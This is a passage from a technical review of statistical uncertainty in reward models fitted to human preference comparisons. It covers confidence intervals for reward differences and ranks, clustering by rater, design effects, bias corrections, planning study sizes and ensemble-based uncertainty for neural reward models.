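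For example, suppose raters rank four equally good answers and each ranking is split into six pairs. The correct variance is then 1.67 times the one that the simple formula gives, so a nominal 95% interval based on that formula covers the true difference about 87% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also show that fitting the whole ranking at once is more precise in large samples, but here it would only reduce the variance to 1.57 times the simple formula's value. Most of the problem therefore comes from the wrong standard error rather than from splitting the rankings.

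Adaptive data collection, in which earlier answers determine which pairs raters see next, also breaks the assumption that comparisons are independent. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say that valid inference under adaptive collection, dependence and a wrong model is largely an open problem.

### The variance of a reward difference

Most uses of a reward model depend on the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both rewards are computed from the same estimate of θ, so their errors are related. Liu and colleagues instead treat the errors as independent and add the variances of the two estimated rewards, arguing that the answers are independent because they come from two different language models. This doesn't make the errors independent, because once the answers exist, their features are fixed and the uncertainty comes from the estimate of θ.

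The estimated difference is the estimate of θ multiplied by φ₀ − φ₁, and its variance is

(φ₀ − φ₁)ᵀS(φ₀ − φ₁)/n = (φ₀ᵀSφ₀ + φ₁ᵀSφ₁ − 2φ₀ᵀSφ₁)/n.

Adding the variances leaves out the last term. Suppose S is the identity matrix, n = 100, φ₀ = (1, 0.5) and φ₁ = (0.9, 0.6). The two variances are 0.0125 and 0.0117, but most of the error is common to both rewards and cancels in the difference.

| Method | Standard error | 95% half-width |
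|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Adding the variances | 0.156 | 0.305 |
| Adding the standard errors | 0.220 | 0.431 |

If the estimated difference were 0.05, the exact interval would run from 0.02 to 0.08 and show that the first answer is better. With the other two methods, the result would count as a tie.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding the standard errors when the answers are not independent. The method for choosing answers to compare in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is similarly conservative. It puts separate upper and lower bounds on each reward and uses the worst-case difference between them. This never makes the interval too narrow, but for similar answers it can hide almost every real difference.

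Adding the variances makes the interval for the reward difference too wide when φ₀ᵀSφ₁ is positive, meaning the errors in the two rewards tend to have the same sign. This is usual for answers with similar features. The interval is too narrow when φ₀ᵀSφ₁ is negative. In the worst case, the two errors are equally large and always have opposite signs, so the true variance is twice the reported one and coverage drops to 83%.

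Whether adding the variances gives a standard error that is too large or too small can depend on the arbitrary choice of origin for the features. If we subtract the midpoint of the two answers' features, (0.95, 0.55), from the features of every answer, all feature differences stay the same, and so do the fit, S and every reward difference. But adding the variances now gives a standard error of 0.010, which is too small, whereas before it gave 0.156, eleven times too large. The exact formula gives 0.014 in both cases.

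Two published examples from the PRISM reward model fit this pattern. The answers are on unrelated subjects and the estimated differences are 0.02 and 1.55, yet both intervals have a half-width of 1.16. A component shared by all answers would produce this match if it dominated the added variances, but two examples are too few to establish that it does. The exact intervals could be considerably narrower.

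An interval for a single reward may not exist even when the interval for a difference does. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two answers, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so its weight is not identifiable. The method they analyse adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix to make it invertible. The uncertainty factor for the first answer's reward is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. The factor for the difference between the answers never exceeds 1. They therefore recommend measuring rewards from a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data.

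### Why penalised estimates need a correction

All of these formulas assume that the estimate's bias is much smaller than its standard error. A penalty on large rewards violates this assumption because it pulls estimates towards zero. If the resulting bias equals one standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 83% of the time. At two standard errors, coverage is 48%. Choosing the penalty that gives the best predictions doesn't help, because that penalty usually accepts some bias in exchange for less variance.

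The shrunken reliabilities from the previous section have this problem. Suppose again that reliabilities have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a rater's own estimate has a standard error of 0.5. Averaged over raters, the interval from 0.69 below the shrunken estimate to 0.69 above it contains the true reliability 95% of the time. But it contains the true reliability in more than 99% of datasets from a rater whose reliability is 1, and in only 78% of datasets from a rater whose reliability is 2.

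A *one-step correction* removes most of the bias. The analyst takes the penalised estimate and makes one step of Newton's method on the likelihood without the penalty:

corrected estimate = penalised estimate + gradient/information.

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters prefer A, and the unpenalised estimate of the reward difference d is 0.99. A penalty of 2d² lowers the estimate to 0.83, where the predicted share preferring A is 0.697. The correction adds (0.73 − 0.697)/(0.697 × 0.303) = 0.16, which brings the estimate back to 0.99.

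The correction is pointless in a model with one parameter, since the unpenalised estimate is available anyway. It becomes useful when a model has too many parameters to be fitted without a penalty. Fan and colleagues' model of smooth preferences over a fixed list of items is one example, because it has a separate choice probability for every rater and pair of items.

They fit these probabilities by least squares with a penalty that favours a small number of shared patterns across raters, then convert the probabilities to log-odds. For rater i and a pair of items, let d̂ be the resulting estimate of the reward difference, P̂ the matching probability, and p_i the chance that the rater judged that pair. The corrected estimate is

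d̂ + (y − P̂)/(p_i P̂(1 − P̂)) if the rater judged the pair, and d̂ otherwise.

Dividing by p_i makes up for the pairs that the rater never saw. Suppose that P̂ is 0.70, the true probability is 0.75 and p_i is 0.5. The correction is +2.86 if the rater picks A, −6.67 if the rater picks B, and 0 if the rater does not judge the pair. Its average is 0.24, close to the initial estimate's shortfall of 0.25. The correction is therefore nearly right on average but far too noisy to use for one rater and one pair. It also works only when the initial estimate is good, because the remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the initial error.

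### Intervals for average and individual preferences

Averaging over raters removes the noise. For m raters, Fan and colleagues show that the mean of the corrected estimates is approximately normal around the raters' true average reward difference, with estimated variance

(1/m²) Σ 1/(p_i P̂_i(1 − P̂_i)).

This interval is for the population average. It is wider than a pooled interval because raters with firm views, who count least in a pooled fit, contribute most to its variance. In the 70/30 population, the average of 1/(P(1 − P)) is 10.2, compared with 4.0 for the pooled vote. If each rater judges the pair with probability one half, a half-width of 0.2 requires about 2,000 raters, and that is just narrow enough to tell the average of −0.2 from zero. The raters also have to judge many other pairs, because the initial fit estimates each rater's tastes from those.

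For one rater there is nobody to average over, so Fan and colleagues borrow information through the shared patterns instead:

1. They split the comparisons at random into two halves and make an initial fit to each.
2. They correct each fit using the comparisons from the other half, so that the errors in the fit are independent of the data used to correct it.
3. They replace each corrected matrix by the closest one with only q patterns, which filters out most of the noise.
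4. They average the two results.

The variance of the final estimate has two parts, one from the rater's own choices on other pairs and one from other raters' choices on the same pair. The interval is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the rater's tastes combine patterns found in the other raters. The theory treats q as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate it, and the interval does not include the uncertainty from estimating it. According to Fan and colleagues, the splitting is there for the proof and makes little difference to how accurate the estimates are in simulations.

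### Intervals for ranks

Separate 95% intervals are unsuitable for a ranking because it involves many reward differences at once. Forty items form 780 pairs, so on average about 39 intervals would not contain the true difference. Computing intervals for ranks requires *simultaneous* intervals for the differences, which all contain their true values together in 95% of repeated datasets.

Given such a set, finding the rank is a matter of counting. Suppose that there are four items and that the intervals for C's reward minus that of each other item are:

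| Compared with | Interval for C's difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 to −0.3 | A is better |
| B | −0.6 to 0.4 | Undecided |
| D | 0.2 to 1.1 | D is worse |

One item is clearly better than C and one is clearly worse, so C ranks second or third. If all the intervals contain the true values, all the ranks derived from them are correct too.

The simplest way to get simultaneous intervals is to widen each one according to the number of pairs. With 780 pairs, this means replacing 1.96 with about 4.0. The resulting intervals are wider than necessary, because differences that involve the same item or the same raters have correlated errors. Fan and colleagues use a *multiplier bootstrap* to account for this correlation. The error in each estimated difference is approximately a sum of contributions from individual comparisons. The bootstrap multiplies each contribution by a random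 draw from a standard normal distribution, sums the products for each pair, and divides by that pair's standard error. It records the largest absolute value over all pairs and repeats the process many times. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96. The procedure takes little compute because it does not require refitting the model.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They took the viewing habits of 780 users on 40 videos as true preferences, simulated comparisons from them, and reported rank intervals for the five best and five worst videos. The intervals for the average ranking contained the true rank for all ten videos and spanned at most seven ranks. The intervals for one user were wider, with one running from 2 to 20. One of that user's intervals, 34 to 38, missed the video's true rank of 33, although Fan and colleagues write that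 these intervals also cover the true ranks. A single miss in one dataset is compatible with a 95% procedure, so we can infer little from it about the method's actual coverage.

A similar method works for N answers that a linear reward model has scored. The analyst draws random errors in θ from a normal distribution with covariance S/n, divides the resulting error in each reward difference by that difference's standard error, and records the largest ratio. This matters for best-of-N sampling, where 128 candidate answers form 8,128 pairs.

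### Finite-sample confidence sets

Large-sample intervals are approximations, and nothing in the theory says how many comparisons are enough. A *finite-sample confidence set* instead holds at every sample size. Zhu and colleagues prove one for a linear reward shared by all raters. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C²(p + log(1/δ))/(κ²n).

Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, θ* is the true value, Σ is the average of zzᵀ, p is the number of features and C is a constant. The number κ equals 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), where R is an assumed upper limit on the size of any reward. This version requires Σ to be invertible. Otherwise, the bound includes an extra term for the constant λ that the method adds to the diagonal of Σ.

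The guarantee makes the set very wide, for three reasons:

- Theorists rarely work out C. Zhu and colleagues prove only that some constant works for every dataset, so an analyst cannot compute the set from their result.
- κ is the information in the least informative comparison that the assumptions allow. The large-sample formula uses the information in the comparisons that raters actually made. Raising R from 1 to 5 makes the set almost 30 times as wide, even if the data stay the same.
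- The set covers all the weights at once, and therefore the reward difference for every possible pair of answers.

For the 100 raters and one pair of answers, the large-sample interval has a half-width of 0.44. With R = 3 and δ = 0.05, the finite-sample set has a half-width of 4.4 even if C is only 1. Reducing that to 0.44 would require 10,000 raters.

The last of the three reasons has a benefit as well as a drawback. An analyst who searches many answers for the one with the best lower bound needs all the intervals to contain their true values at once. The intervals for all possible answers do so in 85% of datasets for a model with two weights, and in fewer than 5% for a model with ten. With 2,048 weights, the analyst would have to replace 1.96 with about 46 to raise this to 95%, even with the large-sample formula. Liu and colleagues allow for this in their theory of best-of-N sampling, where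 the confidence level depends on the number of parameters and the desired guarantee.

Finite-sample sets are therefore mainly tools for proofs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls the underlying inequality a standard tool in recent theory, and uses it to define the worst reward that is still compatible with the data. Zhu and colleagues use their set to show why such caution can help. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which picking the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. This happens because the data rarely include some of the answers, so their estimated rewards can be high by chance. If we instead pick the answer whose reward has the highest lower bound, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

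## How the numbers of raters and comparisons affect accuracy and coverage

Most of the formulas in the previous section depend on the number of comparisons but not on who made them. But 1,000 comparisons from 50 people usually provide less information about a population than the same number from 1,000 people, and a confidence interval calculated without accounting for this can be far too narrow.

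### Two sources of variance

Suppose that the target is the population's average reward difference between two answers, and that J randomly chosen raters compare the answers m times each. The variance of the estimated average is roughly

τ²/J + v/(Jm).

Here τ² is the variance of the true reward difference across raters, and v is the noise variance of a single comparison. The first term comes from which raters happened to take part, and only more raters can reduce it. The second comes from noise in their choices.

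The formula is a linear approximation that treats each comparison as the rater's own reward difference plus independent noise, although a real comparison is a choice between A and B. If the rater picks A with probability P, the choice carries P(1 − P) units of information, and v is the reciprocal of that. So v is about 4 for a rater who finds the answers equally good and about 5.1 for one who picks A 73% of the time.

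With 1,000 comparisons, τ = 1 and v = 4, having 1,000 raters make one comparison each gives a variance of 1/1,000 + 4/1,000 = 0.005 and a standard error of 0.071. Having 50 raters make 20 each gives a variance of 1/50 + 4/1,000 = 0.024 and a standard error of 0.155. An interval that ignores the grouping by rater uses only the second term of the variance, so its standard error is 0.063 in both cases. With 50 raters, this nominal 95% interval covers the average in about 58% of datasets.

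| Raters | Comparisons each | Standard error | Coverage when ignoring raters, linear approximation | Same, for actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.071 | 92% | 95% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.095 | 81% | 87% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.155 | 58% | 66% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.322 | 30% | 35% |

The last column assumes that the raters' differences follow a normal distribution around zero. The approximation is somewhat pessimistic because the variance of a yes-or-no choice already includes some of the disagreement between raters, and all of it when each rater makes only one choice.

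Asking the same people for more comparisons worsens the coverage of confidence intervals that ignore raters. If the 50 raters make 200 comparisons each instead of 20, the correct standard error falls only from 0.155 to 0.143. The standard error that ignores raters falls to 0.020, and the coverage of its intervals drops to 22%.

The first term disappears if the target is the average of these particular raters. That target could be appropriate for a company whose 50 trained raters define its standard, but it doesn't measure the preferences of the company's users.

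### The design effect

The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping increases the variance compared with the same number of independent comparisons:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two comparisons by the same rater. In the linear approximation, ρ = τ²/(τ² + v) = 0.2. With 20 comparisons per rater the design effect is 4.8, so 1,000 comparisons are worth about 208 independent ones. Fifty raters can never provide more than 50/0.2 = 250 comparisons' worth of information, however long they work.

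The design effect also changes how many judgements a test needs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the standard formula n ≈ 2.63/δ² for the number of independent judgements needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% level, where δ is the distance between the vote share and 50%. Detecting a 55–45 split takes 1,051 independent judgements. If each rater makes ten judgements and ρ is 0.17, as it was for actual choices in the example above, it takes about 2,700 judgements from 270 raters.

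Lee also checked for correlation among votes from LM Arena, but grouped them by prompt instead of by rater. The standard errors hardly changed, because users seldom enter the same prompt twice. Grouping by rater could still change them more.

The formula assumes that every rater makes the same number of comparisons, that ρ is the same for all pairs of comparisons by one rater, and that different raters choose independently. If raters make different numbers of comparisons and every comparison has equal weight, m becomes Σm_i²/Σm_i, where m_i is the number made by rater i. Suppose ten raters make 60 comparisons each and forty make 10 each. The total is still 1,000, but the design effect rises from 4.8 to 8.8 and the standard error from 0.155 to 0.210. Giving every rater equal weight lowers the standard error to 0.163 and makes the estimate an average over people instead of over comparisons.

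For a reward model with features, the relevant correlation is between the comparisons' contributions to the gradient, (y − P)z, where y is the choice and z the feature difference. These contributions can be correlated even when the choices are uncorrelated. For example, a rater who likes long answers picks A when A is longer and B when B is longer, so the picks look balanced, but each one pushes the weight on length upwards.

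### Standard errors that account for raters

A *sandwich* variance estimate grouped by rater uses the form A⁻¹GA⁻¹ from the previous section, with A now the total information in the data. To compute G, the analyst adds up each rater's gradient contributions to get a vector s_i, then sums s_i s_iᵀ over raters. For a joint fit, s_i also includes the gradient for the reliability coefficients, and A covers both sets of parameters.

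For example, ten raters each judge the same pair ten times. Seven always pick A and three always pick B, so the fitted probability is 0.7. The sum s_i is 10 × 0.3 = 3 for each of the seven and −7 for each of the three, which gives G = 7 × 9 + 3 × 49 = 210. The total information is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21. The grouped standard error is √210/21 = 0.69, whereas the ordinary formula gives 1/√21 = 0.22.

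Resampling whole raters serves the same purpose. The analyst draws J raters with replacement, keeps all of each drawn rater's comparisons, refits the model and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the refitted estimates is the standard error. Shrinkage reduced error on PRISM by 8.6%, and Raj used 4,000 such resamples to compute a 95% interval of 7.6% to 9.4% for that reduction. Resampling individual comparisons would separate comparisons made by the same rater and again give an interval that is too narrow.

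Both methods correct the interval's width but leave its centre unchanged. If a pooled fit converges to a value other than the population average, the corrected interval covers that other value.

A *random-effects model* estimates the average directly by assuming a distribution for the raters' reward differences, usually a normal one, and fitting its mean and variance together. This needs at least two comparisons from many of the raters, and the result depends on the assumed distribution. In the earlier population, 70% of raters have a difference of +1 and 30% have −3, so the true average is −0.2. With two comparisons per rater, a normal distribution with a mean of about +0.17 reproduces the frequencies of all possible pairs of choices, so the data can't reveal that the assumed distribution is wrong.

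### When there are few raters

All three remedies must estimate the variation between raters from the raters in the sample. In a balanced design with normally distributed differences, an uncorrected sandwich interval covers the target about 94% of the time with 50 raters, 90% with ten and 85% with five. Multiplying the standard error by √(J/(J − 1)) and replacing 1.96 with the value from a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom (2.26 for ten raters, 2.78 for five) restores 95% coverage in this design. Coverage can still fall below 95% when a few people made most of the comparisons, or when only a few judged pairs that differ in the feature of interest.

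Large reward models have a related problem. The matrix G is a sum over J raters whose contributions add up to zero at the best fit, so its rank is at most J − 1. The PRISM model of Liu and colleagues has 2,085 parameters, but PRISM has only 1,396 raters, so a grouped sandwich estimate would give a standard error of exactly zero for hundreds of independent combinations of parameters. Resampling raters avoids the exact zeros, but each resample leaves out about 37% of the raters on average, which makes an already difficult fit less stable.

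Random-effects models need many raters for a different reason, which is to estimate the variance between raters accurately. With J raters, the relative standard error of that estimate is at least √(2/(J − 1)) under normality, which is 47% for ten raters and 20% for 50.

### One parameter for each rater

Adding raters can make coverage worse if each one adds a parameter to the model. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that in such models, maximum likelihood estimates of the shared parameters can converge to the wrong values.

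Suppose all raters have the same reward difference d between answers A and B, but rater i also has a tendency c_i to pick whichever answer appears first. Rater i's log-odds of picking A are d + c_i when A comes first and d − c_i when B does. Each rater judges the pair once in each order, and the analyst jointly fits one d for all raters and a separate c_i for each.

A rater who picks the first answer both times, or the second answer both times, gets an infinite c_i and contributes nothing to the estimate of d. Every other rater picks the same answer twice and gets c_i = 0. The fit then treats that rater's two choices as independent evidence about d, so the estimate is log(N_A/N_B), where N_A and N_B are the numbers of raters who picked A twice and B twice. But the true odds of picking A twice rather than B twice are e^(2d), so the estimate converges to 2d as the number of raters grows. For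 example, if d is 0.5, the estimate approaches 1.0.

*Conditional likelihood* solves this case by using only the odds that do not depend on c_i. The resulting estimate, half of log(N_A/N_B), converges to d.

This kind of bias shrinks as 1/m, while the standard error shrinks as 1/√(Jm), so the ratio of bias to standard error grows as √(J/m). Quadrupling the number of raters, J, doubles this ratio if the number of comparisons per rater, m, stays the same.

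Conditional likelihood does not work for models with one reliability per rater, because the quantity to condition on depends on the unknown reward weights. Two other corrections are available:

- Treating the reliabilities as draws from a population distribution removes the separate parameters, at the price of an assumption about the distribution's shape.
- A *split-panel jackknife* fits the model to all the data and then to each half of every rater's comparisons. Twice the full estimate minus the average of the two half estimates cancels the part of the bias proportional to 1/m. It needs enough comparisons for the half fits to be finite.

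For average rewards, Aiyer and Shao offer a correction that needs few comparisons from most raters. It uses the series described earlier, in which term k depends on whether a rater's first k choices all agree. For each rater, the method draws a random number K, uses only the first K comparisons, and divides each term by the probability that K is large enough to include it. The estimate is unbiased if K has no upper limit. In simulations that varied the smallest gap in average reward, the method used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per rater on average, although a few raters had to make many more. The number needed depends on the strongest preferences in the population, because raters who almost always pick the same answer contribute many terms.

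### Many reward features

A model can also have too many shared parameters. Sur and Candès (2018) showed in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that logistic regression can be unreliable even when it meets the common rule of thumb of ten observations per feature.

One simulation used 4,000 observations and 800 independent features, with weights set so that the true log-odds had a variance of 5. The estimated weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. With that much inflation, if 73% of raters prefer answer A, the estimate would typically be 82%. The estimated weights also varied much more than the Fisher information implies. For a feature with a true weight of zero, the standard deviation was 4.75 instead of 2.66.

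The distortion was smaller with ten observations per feature. The coverage figures in the table follow from the two standard deviations, and apply to a feature whose true weight is zero.

| Observations per feature | Inflation of weights | Actual standard deviation | From Fisher information | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.17 | 3.35 | 2.66 | 88% |
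| 5 | 1.50 | 4.75 | 2.66 | 73% |

In practice, software computes the standard error from the inflated weights, so the result is larger than 2.66 but still too small. With five observations per feature, a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level wrongly rejected a zero weight 10.8% of the time. For nonzero weights, the inflation also moves the interval away from the true weight.

When a large dataset has fewer than two observations per feature, some combination of features almost always separates the choices perfectly, so no finite estimate exists. This happens even if the choices are coin tosses, and stronger preferences raise the number of observations per feature needed to avoid it.

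Sur and Candès found that the inflation and the extra variance depend only on the ratio of features to observations and the variance of the true log-odds. Their correction estimates the variance of the log-odds from how far the data can be thinned before a perfect separation appears. The analyst can then divide the weights by the predicted inflation and use the predicted standard deviation. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated features, which is essential for features from a language model. Neither correction was designed for several comparisons from one rater or for reliabilities that multiply the reward.

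The PRISM model has about 16 training comparisons per parameter, so its distortion is probably milder than in the second row of the table. Real preferences also tend to be noisier than in the simulation, which reduces the distortion further.

### A wrong rater model

More data reduce the problems caused by having many features, but not the bias from a wrong model of how raters differ. With such a bias, coverage falls as the data grow, as in the 70/30 example. If v = 4, even a bias of 0.1 lowers coverage to 83% with 400 independent comparisons, 48% with 1,600 and 2% with 6,400.

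One way to detect the problem is to estimate the same quantity from different kinds of pairs. In the earlier example with reliabilities of 2 and 0.2, a pooled fit puts the difference between A and C at 1.84 if raters compare each with B, but at 1.33 if they compare A with C directly. With a correct model, the two estimates would differ only by sampling error. Detecting this discrepancy with 80% probability takes about 470 comparisons of each pair, all from different raters. Smaller discrepancies take many more, and they can still make coverage far too low in a large dataset.

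### Studies of how to divide a fixed budget

Several recent studies consider how to allocate a fixed number of judgements. Most examine how many people should judge each item, which is a different question from how many items each person should judge. They also usually test whether data can distinguish two AI models, instead of estimating a reward.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to datasets in which several people labelled each item. One simulated AI model answered exactly like the population of raters, and the other answered with some added noise. For budgets of 100 to 50,000 judgements, they varied the number of items and the number of judgements per item, and looked for the smallest budget that distinguished the two models at the 5% level. The table lists this budget and the number of judgements per item that gave the clearest result. Accuracy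 compares the most common answers, and total variation compares the full distributions of answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Judgements per item | Total variation: budget | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
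| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

With a fixed budget, it is generally better to collect one or two judgements on each of many items to learn the majority's answer, but many judgements on each of fewer items to learn the distribution of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found, using seven datasets, that collecting as many as 100 judgements per item can make results more reproducible for the same budget.

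The split in the last row, with 250 judgements on roughly a single tweet, works only because the fitted simulator makes all the tweets nearly alike. Prompts to a language model vary much more. The narrowest confidence intervals also came from different splits than the clearest tests did. These intervals used only one to eight judgements per item for total variation, and one for accuracy.

The simulator also treated judgements of different items as independent, as if no rater judged more than one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling real judgements. In the toxicity data, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the resampling preserved these batches, the number of judgements needed to distinguish the models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

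In DICES, 123 people judged all 350 conversations. With 5,000 judgements, keeping the same raters across conversations instead of drawing new ones for each raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. When the raters stay the same, collecting more judgements per conversation also requires more raters, so the advantage of many judgements per conversation in this design may partly reflect the τ²/J term.

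*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied a different problem, how well a few labels predict the labels that other people give. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed labelling budget across all items did better than concentrating it on some of them, and the difference was significant in 14. On IEMOCAP, one of its three datasets, the first additional label on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583, and the second by 0.221.

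A stable ranking needs less data than precise scores do. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech synthesis in Indian languages, compared rankings from subsets of raters with the ranking from all raters. With seven systems, about 100 raters were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95, but the 95% intervals for the scores were still 21.5 points wide on average. With five systems, reaching the same correlation took about 200 raters, and the intervals averaged 17.4 points wide. The subsets were part of the full data, so some of the agreement between the rankings came from this overlap.

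For a reward model, a new pair of answers usually gives more information about the feature weights than another judgement of an old pair. This and the variance formula are reasons to have many raters each judge a moderate number of different pairs, with enough repeats to measure how raters differ.

### Planning a study

The best number of comparisons per rater depends on what it costs to recruit a rater. If recruiting costs c_r and each comparison costs c_c, the cheapest design for a given precision has

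m = √((v/τ²) × (c_r/c_c)).

With v = 4, τ² = 1, and costs of $2 to recruit each rater and $0.50 per comparison, each rater should make four comparisons. A rater who needs expensive training should make more.

A study can then be planned in six steps:

1. Choose the target and the required half-width h of its interval. The smallest difference that would change a decision is a good guide. Lee suggests using the difference found in a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but such a pilot is too imprecise. In Lee's example, 56% of 50 judgements favour one model, which implies a requirement of 731 judgements. The 95% interval for that share runs from 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be below 70, or there could be no difference to find.
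2. Run a pilot that records who made each comparison and includes several comparisons per person, for example 60 raters with ten each. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods, which includes maximum likelihood, cannot consistently estimate the variance between raters without information about them.
3. Estimate the variance components. If the raters' individual estimates have a variance of 1.4 and v is 4, then τ² is about 1.4 − 4/10 = 1.0. With 60 raters, the 95% interval for τ² runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.5. Individual estimates from ten choices can be infinite, so in practice a random-effects fit is safer than this subtraction.
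4. Calculate the number of raters, J = (τ² + v/m)/(h/1.96)², for several values of m, and repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value of τ².
5. Compare the total number of comparisons with the number of reward features, and the number of raters with the number of parameters. If either ratio is low, use fewer features or simulate the whole procedure before relying on its intervals.
6. Halfway through data collection, estimate the variance components again and adjust the number of raters. Base the decision on the width of the interval and not on whether it excludes zero, because stopping at the first significant result produces too many false findings.

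For a half-width of 0.2 and the costs above, the fourth step gives:

| Comparisons per rater | Raters if τ² = 1 | Total comparisons | Cost | Raters if τ² = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 481 | 481 | $1,203 | 529 |
| 4 | 193 | 772 | $772 | 241 |
| 10 | 135 | 1,350 | $945 | 183 |
| 20 | 116 | 2,320 | $1,392 | 164 |

The first row is only a benchmark, because one comparison per rater cannot identify the average reward without further assumptions. If τ² is 1, no design with fewer than 97 raters can reach this precision, even with unlimited comparisons from each.

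In a reward model with features, τ² and v differ between pairs of answers, so the analyst can repeat the calculation for a sample of the pairs of interest and plan for one that needs more data than most. If the target is an average over prompts, such as the overall difference between two language models, the variance has a third term, equal to the variance between prompts divided by the number of prompts. Adding raters reduces this term only if they also bring new prompts.

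## Uncertainty estimates for large neural reward models

The interval formulas in the earlier sections assume a linear reward with fixed features. Developers often train the whole network, so the features also depend on the data. For a network with 8 billion weights, the Fisher information matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and it would have no inverse because there are far more weights than comparisons. Researchers therefore use substitutes that need less computation but measure different things.

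| Method | What its uncertainty measures | Coverage guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained on the same data | Randomness in training | None |
| Ensemble refitted to simulated or resampled data | Limited data and randomness in training | Approximate, for the reward |
| Dropout | Sensitivity to removing random units | None |
| Laplace approximation on the last layer | Limited data, if the features are fixed | Approximate, for the reward, in large samples |
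| Mean and variance outputs | Disagreement and inconsistency among raters | None |
| Conformal intervals | The gap between predictions and ratings | For a new rating, on average over answers |

In this table, "the reward" means whatever the fit converges to. For a pooled fit, that is usually not the average reward.

### Intervals for rewards and intervals for ratings

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the average score that all raters would give an answer. A *prediction interval* is a range for one new observation, such as the next rater's score. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) explains that a confidence interval reflects only epistemic uncertainty, while a prediction interval also includes the noise in the observations.

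Suppose that 100 raters score an answer on a 100-point scale, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the population's mean runs from 46 to 54, but the prediction interval for the next score runs from 11 to 89. With 10,000 raters, the confidence interval shrinks to about 49.6 to 50.4 and the prediction interval hardly changes. A wide prediction interval can therefore mean that the reward model's estimate of the mean score is uncertain, or that raters disagree about the answer.

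Prediction intervals are nearly useless for comparisons. If 73% of raters prefer A, predicting "A" is right 73% of the time, so a 95% prediction set has to contain both answers.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. The average of their outputs serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. Training several complete language models takes a lot of computation, so the members usually share most of their weights. *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty methods from February 2026, includes two such designs. One places 20 small networks, called heads, on top of a frozen language model. The other trains eight *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra weights inside the language model's layers, so that the members can also learn different features.

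The members normally learn from the same comparisons and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Sluijterman and colleagues write the prediction of member i as

prediction_i = truth + e_data + e_training,i.

The error e_data comes from having a limited dataset and is the same for every member. The variance of the average of M members is therefore

σ²_data + σ²_training/M,

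but the spread between members reveals only σ²_training. Suppose σ_data is 0.3 and σ_training is 0.1. With five members, an interval of 1.96 times the members' standard deviation on each side of the average covers the truth about 48% of the time, and adding more members hardly helps.

The problem is worst for linear heads on fixed features. Their loss usually has a single minimum, so fully trained heads agree exactly, however few comparisons there are. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its random starting weights. This preserves some spread, but how much depends on the penalty's strength. In the published formula, the penalty's weight relative to the average loss stays the same as the dataset grows, so this part of the spread need not shrink with more data.

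A second penalty keeps rewards close to zero, because comparisons do not determine their level. If one member gives A and B rewards of 1 and 0 and another gives them 6 and 5, the difference is 1 for both members, but their rewards for A have a standard deviation of 3.5. Computing the spread of the reward difference instead avoids this problem.

To measure the error from limited data, Sluijterman and colleagues propose an extra round of training:

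1. Train M networks as usual, and save each network's state shortly before the end of training.
2. Simulate new observations from each finished network.
3. Return to the saved state and repeat the last part of training on the simulated data.
4. Use the average squared change in the prediction as the estimate of σ²_data.

A network retrained from a late state of its training will probably end near the same minimum, so the change mostly reflects the new data. If the repeated part is a fraction r of the training, training and partly retraining M networks takes as much compute as training M(1 + r) networks. The resulting intervals provably have at least their nominal coverage if the errors are normal and centred on zero, and if retraining reproduces the data error correctly.

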